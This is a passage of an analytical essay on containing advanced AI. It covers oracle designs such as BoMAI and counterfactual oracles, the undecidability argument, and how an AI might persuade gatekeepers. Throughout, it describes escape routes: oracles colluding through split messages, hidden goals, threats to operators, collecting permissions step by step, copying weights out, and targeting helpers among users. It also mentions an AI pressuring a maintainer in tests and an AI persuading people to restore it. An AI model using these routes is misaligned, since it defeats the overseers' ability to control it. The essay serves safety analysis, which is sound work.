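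BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Gaining power outside the room therefore wouldn't increase that reward. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious".

But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could mistakenly model its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory instead of the number the operator enters. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the evidence fits both models equally well. If BoMAI adopts the mistaken model, it may expect to gain from tricking the operator into starting something outside that will later alter the memory.

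Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a factor β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make that weight 1,024 times smaller. A model in which the outside world stays frozen while the door is shut should need less memory than one that tracks how outside events might change the reward.

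Their proof that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious needs several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers from the start. This makes the algorithm hopelessly impractical, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to meddle outside uses more memory than the true model does.
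- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.

The most debatable assumption is that every dangerous model of the real world uses more memory than the true one. To support it, Cohen and colleagues looked at learning programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, and found that those for larger environments used more memory. That is reasonable evidence that modelling a bigger system takes more memory, but it is far from proof that the assumption holds for every dangerous model.

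Even if all the assumptions hold, the proof covers only the long run. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove how many episodes that takes. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, especially as people could teach it this through repetition, but they describe their argument as "hand-waving". A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusion and still calls BoMAI impractical.

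BoMAI also has an incentive to persuade the operator to give it a high reward. Its answers will be convincing, but they will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer and try again. For example, they could ask for the best argument against a proposal in the next episode. This works for a faulty proof, but an answer that somebody uses before finding the flaw could do a lot of damage, and BoMAI has no incentive to prevent damage outside the room.

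BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside its box unless the operator rewards it. Cohen and colleagues answer that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That seems right if the operator recognises the threat, but doing nothing doesn't protect against a trick. It also means giving up whatever useful answer the operator went in to get.

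### When several oracles work together

Developers might want to use several oracles to get around the limits on each one. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, when people trust messages of at most 5 bits. Developers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Even if people have checked each oracle's 32 possible messages, the two oracles together can produce 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked.

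Each oracle could then supply half of a dangerous message. When people read the whole message, they release both oracles, which earn more reward than they would have by answering correctly. The oracles might not need to communicate if each could work out what the other would write. The remedy is to check and reward one oracle's half before asking the other anything, but many questions don't allow this because half an answer often can't be judged alone.

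Counterfactual oracles have a similar problem. After an erasure, people have no answer and may be tempted to ask another oracle the same question. If the erased oracle predicted this, its answer would describe a world in which people read the other oracle's answer, and could help to make the other's prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. If 1 in 100 answers is erased, going without one is a minor loss for a routine forecast, but people in an emergency might not accept it.

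Another suggestion is to build several slightly different oracles and show people an answer only if all of them agree. This should catch errors that the oracles make independently. It offers much less protection if the oracles have the same aims, because they may all give the same manipulative answer.

### A predictor without goals

The designs above accept that the AI has goals and try to make manipulation useless or impossible. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building an AI that has no goals, which they call a Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, tend to preserve themselves and so come into conflict with people. They doubt that training an AI to imitate people is any safer, since people are agents too.

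A Scientist AI would help researchers understand the world without having goals of its own. It could also serve as a guardrail around an AI agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI might estimate the chance of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high. Unlike the warden in the persuasion experiments, such a guardrail could stop an agent without having to convince anybody.

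*Oracle AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, gives an argument that any intelligent predictor must have goals. Only a few of the very many things an oracle could believe are correct. Something must select the correct ones, and that selection is by definition an optimisation process with the goal of having correct beliefs.

The argument doesn't show that a system that selects among beliefs will also act to change the world. A weather model selects among possible forecasts, but it doesn't intervene in the weather, because nothing in its design compares actions by their effects on the world. Selecting accurate beliefs becomes dangerous when the system can also choose actions that would make it more accurate, such as getting more computers or steering people towards easier questions. Bengio and colleagues outline ways to guard against such agency emerging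 unexpectedly, but their proposal is a research plan, and it isn't yet known whether the safeguards would work in a very capable system.

Their proposal also doesn't remove the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. In the example of the 26 companies, the network had no goals, but rewarding accuracy alone could have favoured a prediction that changed the outcome. A predictor without goals would need training that doesn't reward it for influencing readers, which is what erasures are for.

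### An AI that ignores the reward

Developers may try to train an AI to maximise reward and end up with one that has other aims. Training selects for systems that score well, and a system with other aims could also score well if it understood that doing so was useful. BoMAI avoids this problem in theory because Cohen and colleagues define it as an exact reward maximiser. A practical system that only approximated BoMAI might not aim to maximise reward.

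The counterfactual oracle is especially exposed to hidden goals. Suppose that an oracle values its release at v. It can write a message that has a probability q of getting it released if people read it, but which would lower its score by d after an erasure. Writing the message is worthwhile to it if

0.99 × qv > 0.01 × d, or qv > d / 99.

If the message has a one-in-ten chance of working, sending it is worthwhile for an oracle that values release at just over a tenth of the lost score. Rare erasures let people read nearly every answer, but they mean the oracle gives up little expected score by misbehaving. If erasures happened half the time, release would have to be worth more than ten times the lost score, but people could read only half of the answers.

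A fixed list gives better protection here because it restricts the AI whatever its goals are. An AI with a hidden goal can still pick the most harmful option or encode a message in its answers over many episodes. But somebody or something would have to decode that message, and an operator who sees "company 17" one day and "company 405" the next is unlikely to read them as an argument for release. BoMAI's sealed room offers an intermediate level of protection. It stops the AI from acting directly while the door is shut, but the operator still leaves with whatever the AI has written.

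Developers can combine these protections. A counterfactual oracle that may answer only with a whole number from 0 to 25 can send less than 5 bits per answer, which leaves very little room for persuasion even if the oracle doesn't care about its score. But it can't explain its answer or write a computer program. This loss of usefulness is probably the biggest practical objection to such designs, since a developer who wants a program written will be tempted to use a less restricted AI. A well-confined oracle also doesn't stop anyone else from building an agent.

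People may also become dependent on a successful oracle, as the abstract of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns. An oracle that has chosen the right research project 50 times could gain great influence without writing anything persuasive.

### What the undecidability proof rules out

In a paper released as a preprint in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They rely on a result about the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

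They prove their own result by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. No procedure can do this in every case, so Harm can't exist.

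The proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible program, so it doesn't show that any particular box will fail. Although no procedure can solve the halting problem in general, it is easy to see that a program that prints one word and then ends will halt.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, the busy beaver problem, has since illustrated this. The problem is to find how much a very simple kind of program can do before stopping, and it has no general solution. In 2016 they noted that it was still open for machines with five states, where the record was 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine that stops can run for longer. The proof took an enormous amount of work for such tiny programs, which supports Alfonseca and colleagues' view that checking a superintelligence would be hard, though that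 is a much weaker claim than that it would be impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that people can verify restricted kinds of program, and say that engineers do so for train scheduling. But they argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, because it would need to run any program and take in the state of the world. That is a serious objection to verifying the AI itself. A fixed list of answers avoids this objection, because people only have to judge 1,000 possible answers rather than predict everything the AI might compute. They may misjudge some, but the halting problem doesn't prevent them from trying.

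The proof also uses a very demanding definition of containment, which requires a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A real laboratory can accept a more cautious strategy that blocks everything it can't show to be safe, even though this will also block some harmless programs and answers. Similarly, a gatekeeper who demands strong evidence will sometimes keep a safe AI in its box.

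Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people use phones every day without proof that no app will set off a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence extends to a superintelligence, and they are right that experience with ordinary software is poor evidence about one. But their doubt comes from how little anyone knows about such a machine, so it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

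## What a persuaded person can hand over

An AI that persuades a guard can use whatever power the guard already has, so whom it persuades matters as well as how skilfully it argues. Even if it completely wins over a cleaner, it gains only the access that the cleaner's keys allow, though in some buildings that includes every room.

Economists study a version of this as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a house buyer, hires an agent who has other interests and knows things the buyer doesn't. According to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) identifies two such problems in an AI project. The sponsors have the familiar problem of making sure the engineers serve them, and the engineers have the new problem of making sure the AI does what they want. A persuaded guard connects the two, because the AI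 escapes the engineers' control by persuading one of the sponsors' own agents to help it. Ordinary measures against disloyal employees are therefore also measures against a persuasive AI.

Persuasion can replace granted authority if the AI only needs access to one system. A borrowed password opens a mailbox just as well as an officially issued one. But granted authority also brings other people's cooperation. Technicians keep the system running, and colleagues who notice the AI reading the mailbox don't report it, because that is its job. If the AI talked someone into lending a password, anyone else who finds out has a reason to revoke its access.

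The exception is an AI that persuades the people entitled to decide, such as a laboratory's director or board. Their decision gives it real authority, even if they made it for bad reasons. The role-play games always work like this, since the rules give the gatekeeper the right to release the AI.

### From a changed mind to lasting access

For persuasion to produce lasting access, the AI has to move someone, that person has to have the power to act, nobody must stop them, and the access has to last long enough to be useful. If m, a, u and d are the chances of these four things, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of lasting access is

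m × a × u × d.

Suppose the AI persuades the person half the time, a persuaded person can grant wider access alone 40% of the time, nobody opposes the change 30% of the time, and the access lasts long enough half the time. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. An AI that persuaded everyone would raise this only to 6%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation slightly understates the AI's chances. A very persuasive AI could choose the most useful person to persuade, talk them into hiding what they did, and perhaps talk a supervisor out of acting on a warning. Better persuasion might therefore raise all four chances. How much it could raise the last three depends on how much they involve people the AI can reach.

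It is easier to persuade people to agree than to act. A guard might come to believe that the AI deserves its freedom and still not want to lose a job over it. In the forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, a participant named remade guessed that three kinds of people would resist best: very honest people who had promised not to release the AI, paranoid people who didn't trust even their own judgement, and people so content with life that the AI had little to offer them. But remade also worried that the paranoid people might be too unstable. Another participant, Saerain, admitted to being "a very poor candidate" because he thought a superintelligence was extremely unlikely to be malicious. These are only guesses, but a laboratory could at least ask job applicants how likely they think it is that a superintelligence would be malicious.

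Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who took LaMDA's side, had no power to release the model, so his support did not give it wider access. A laboratory can arrange this deliberately by withholding that power from the people who talk to the AI. Arenamontanus suggested in the same thread that the AI's answers should go to someone other than the person asking the questions. The AI would then get no replies from its reader, so it would find it much harder to learn what persuades them.

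Bostrom's tripwires could help at the third step, where somebody has to notice. A tripwire shuts the project down if it detects an attempt to breach the box, new abilities in regular tests, or suspicious changes in the AI's internal processing. All three checks monitor the AI, so a persuaded guard who unlocks the door may not set off any of them. The laboratory would also have to log and review what its staff do. As IEET notes, Bostrom also expects developers to become impatient with tripwires that keep interrupting their work, and an impatient manager may need very little persuading to turn one off.

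Byzantine Laser pointed out that prisons use layers of guards so that persuading one guard isn't enough. A guard on the cell block who wants to help a prisoner escape still has to get past another guard at the front door, who probably doesn't care about that prisoner. Knowing this also makes the first guard less likely to try. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the chance that persuasion succeeds at all.

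How long access has to last depends on what the AI would use it for. Suppose copying the AI to an outside computer means sending one terabyte of data. This would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, and just over nine days at ten megabits per second. Staff who check the connection every morning would probably be too late to stop the faster transfer but would have plenty of time to stop the slower one. The slow cable is also what *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* would call a "dumb" precaution. In the paper's example, an oracle might hack a very advanced lock but can't kick down a wall without limbs. A slow cable doesn't help against an AI that only needs to send one short message to an accomplice.

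### A release, a series of permissions, or a helper

A full release gives the AI more access than any reasonable job would, and it has no end date. After the gatekeeper agrees, the laboratory can still switch off the AI if it is running on the laboratory's own computers. The release becomes irreversible once the AI has copied itself somewhere the laboratory can't reach.

An AI could also ask for a series of small permissions, each of which seems reasonable. A coding assistant might first ask to read the project's files, then to run programs, then to download a missing component, and later to email a supplier. Reading private files is fairly safe if the AI can't send anything out, and sending email is fairly safe if it knows nothing secret, but an AI that can do both can leak the files. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and someone who judges each request by itself doesn't consider any of these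 combinations.

Authority granted for a particular job is usually easier to check than permissions the AI has collected one at a time, because it can be compared with the job's description. Nobody ever decided that the AI should have all the permissions it collected, but each one is easy to withdraw as long as somebody remembers giving it. Developers can make every permission expire at the end of a session, so that the AI has to ask again. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also recommends resetting the oracle after each run, which would prevent some long-term plans. An AI that can't remember an earlier permission will find it harder to build on, unless the person it talks to mentions it.

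A third possibility is that a persuaded person acts for the AI while it remains confined to the text channel. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking people. It compares this to crime bosses running their empires from prison, and suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

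The supplement's examples of existing systems are less alarming. In one, language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In another, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Going to a parade is lawful, free and meant to be fun, so the turnout is poor evidence that people would break rules for an AI. The examples do show that an AI with no access to the physical world can get people to do things there.

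The protests over GPT-4o are a better example. The model came back because OpenAI, which had the authority to restore it, chose to do so, but writers disagree about the model's role. abramdemski, in *abramdemski's Shortform*, claims that it "has resisted shutdown" in real life and that its "brainwashed minions" got it back online. That attributes too much to the model. Yudkowsky and Soares, who would have every reason to agree with the claim, say that GPT-4o was reflexively flattering its users and wasn't trying to gather supporters.

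A helper can do whatever their job, money and skills allow, but they may do it badly or change their mind. If the laboratory finds out, it can take away the helper's access and stop them from talking to the AI, though it can't make them forget what they have learned or stop them from talking to journalists as Lemoine did.

Under the rules of the games, the AI doesn't win by gaining small permissions or a helper. A gatekeeper could give it a limited internet connection, promise to carry out its wishes for the rest of their life, and still win by refusing to release it.

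| What the AI has | Scope | Duration | How people can withdraw it | Do the games test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted authority | What the job requires, if somebody defined the job well | Until the job or permission ends | The people responsible cancel it openly | No |
| Full release | Everything the AI can reach | No end date | They switch it off, if it hasn't yet copied itself | Yes |
| A series of small permissions | Grows with each request | Until someone reviews the permissions or they expire | They cancel each one, if they know about it | No |
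| A person who acts for the AI | Whatever that person can do | As long as the person stays loyal | They remove the person's access and cut off contact | No |

People can't always easily withdraw authority they have granted. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that people wouldn't dare to turn it off, whatever it did. Such an AI wouldn't need to persuade anyone to keep it running.

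### Sharing the decision among several people

A laboratory with three gatekeepers can be much safer or much less safe than a laboratory with one. Suppose that the AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of them, and that these chances are independent. If any one of them can release the AI, the risk is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%.

If all three have to agree, it is

0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If two out of three people are enough, the risk is 2.8%. With the same three people, changing the rule they work under can change the risk by a factor of up to 271.

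It is very optimistic to assume that the three gatekeepers decide independently, because they are all listening to the same AI. They may also have similar training and beliefs, and the third may not want to hold out alone once the other two have agreed. Suppose that in 5% of cases the AI finds a single argument that persuades all three. Requiring unanimity can't bring the risk below 5%, and neither can adding more gatekeepers if the same argument would persuade them too.

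The table compares the two assumptions. Each gatekeeper still has a 10% chance of giving in overall, but in the last column half of that chance comes from the shared argument.

| Who can release the AI | Independent gatekeepers | One argument moves all three in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Any two together | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 5.0% |

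If any one gatekeeper can release the AI, a shared weakness lowers the risk, because the gatekeepers' failures then coincide and so happen on fewer occasions. But if all of them must agree, a shared weakness makes the arrangement about 50 times less safe. A laboratory that requires unanimity should therefore choose people who are unlikely to make the same mistake. Three gatekeepers who all feel obliged to act on any argument they can't refute are hardly better than one. It would help more to include someone uninterested in such arguments, or someone who sees only the results of independent tests and nothing the AI has written.

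In one of Yudkowsky's untried variants, any member of a committee can free the AI, but may also report its secret approaches. Suppose that the AI approaches three members in turn, with a 10% chance of persuading each, and that half of those who refuse report the conversation, after which the laboratory shuts the AI down. The AI's chance of success is then

0.1 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.45² × 0.1 ≈ 0.165.

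Reporting alone reduces the risk from 27% to about 17%. If everyone who refused also reported, the risk would fall to 10%, the same as with a single gatekeeper. Reporting takes little effort, but it assumes that people recognise an improper approach, and an AI could begin with something so mild that nobody would think of reporting it.

Unanimity also makes it harder for a safe AI to get out. The careful gatekeeper described earlier releases 90% of safe AIs and 1% of dangerous ones. Three such gatekeepers, judging independently and required to agree, would release about 73% of safe AIs and only one dangerous AI in a million. With the same even odds and stakes as before, their expected gain is about 0.36, compared with a loss of 0.045 for one gatekeeper acting alone. If one dangerous AI in 200 could fool all three at once, the gain would fall to about 0.12, which is still better than refusing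 every time.

None of the games with a known result used a committee, so nobody knows which figures are realistic. In Byzantine Laser's thread, Arenamontanus warned that badly organised groups can be very stupid and called building smart ones "a black art we do not yet understand".

### How much superhuman social skill would change

Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would particularly help an AI trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book, the AI could use it to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wants. An AI that lacked this skill but was very good at AI research might develop it. Bostrom thinks limiting an AI's capabilities could be useful early in its development. But in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he says people can't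 expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time", because it might trick its gatekeepers.

Yudkowsky and Soares come to much the same conclusion. The Spectator reports that their book says a new superintelligence would probably need people to let it work at first, and might have to manipulate them. This concession is useful to anyone designing safeguards, because it means there could be a period when the AI depends on human cooperation and people can still refuse it. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that the AI would know this and behave well until that period ended.

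Adding more gatekeepers is a weak defence against superhuman social skill. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* expects an advanced oracle to exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses more skilfully than any human. On that view, a second gatekeeper gives the AI another person whose grudges and ambitions it can use, and large organisations contain many grudges and ambitions.

The case for divided authority is stronger where the safeguard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as with a slow cable, which no argument can speed up. The AI can't directly persuade a tester who never reads its messages, although a persuaded colleague could still pass the argument on. The same paper suggests checking a random sample of the oracle's answers, chosen after it has given them, so that it can't tell which lies will go unchecked. Bostrom's superpowers are relative to the abilities of the agents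 around the AI, so guards with help from other AI systems may be at less of a disadvantage than guards working alone.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against dismissing containment because of what Yudkowsky said about it long ago. It notes that people can contain a superintelligence either at the source, as in the games, or where it tries to do harm. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence for anyone, including a scientist whom an AI has completely won over.

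The post concedes that this wouldn't be much use if AI improved so quickly that people were as outmatched as medieval knights facing nuclear weapons. The real disagreement seems to be about how large the AI's advantage would be. If it is far beyond everyone in every relevant skill, it will probably find a person or a machine that somebody forgot to protect. If it is only somewhat better than people at persuasion, it has to get through several safeguards that don't all fail for the same reason, and a well-run laboratory has a decent chance of stopping it.

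### The objection that nobody boxes AI

Many people now find the question outdated. Datawitch wrote in the discussion of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* that "we don't even try to use AI boxes", since OpenAI and Google gave their AIs free internet access within months of launching them. A reader agreed that the old assumption looked a little silly. They predicted that a company that creates a potentially deadly AI will connect it first to the internet and then to email, household devices and drones, because it has to pay for the research somehow. Jeffrey Hemphill, another LessWrong member, calls the experiment "pretty dated".

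An AI doesn't need to persuade anyone to give it a web browser when its maker has already given it one. The long campaign against confining AIs to "boxes" may have contributed to this by convincing people that boxes were useless before anyone had built a good one. Competition would probably have led makers to give AIs this access anyway.

But deployed systems still have limits, and people can lift them. People decide whether an assistant may spend money, change a live database or approve its own code, and whether a new model is safe to release. These people are gatekeepers too, and they may be easier to persuade than the gatekeepers in the games, because they are busy and expect to say yes most of the time.

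Internet access also lets an AI talk to far more people. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a million would break the rules for it, it has 100 willing helpers, while a boxed AI with a single gatekeeper would almost certainly have none. Most of these helpers would have little of use to give. If one user in 10,000 has access to something dangerous, and these users are as willing to help as anyone else, the expected number of willing helpers with such access is only 0.01. An AI that could identify the users with access and concentrate on them would do better.

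Most of the incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 involved staff misconfiguring a test or a model finding a technical route past its restrictions, rather than an AI persuading someone to give it access. The attempt to pressure a software maintainer in the AISI tests was unusual in relying on persuasion, and it failed.

Some prison escapes are similar. One of datawitch's readers, who worked in a hospital system, remembered two security alerts about prisoners who had escaped their escorts while there for treatment. At least one was at large for several days. Nothing in the reader's account suggests that the prisoners had convinced anyone they deserved to be free.

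The 2026 incidents are good evidence that laboratories should fix their test environments before worrying about AIs talking people into giving them wider access. They are weaker evidence that persuasion wouldn't work, because an AI that finds an open connection has no reason to persuade anyone. If laboratories close the technical routes, the people who can still grant access will become more important targets.
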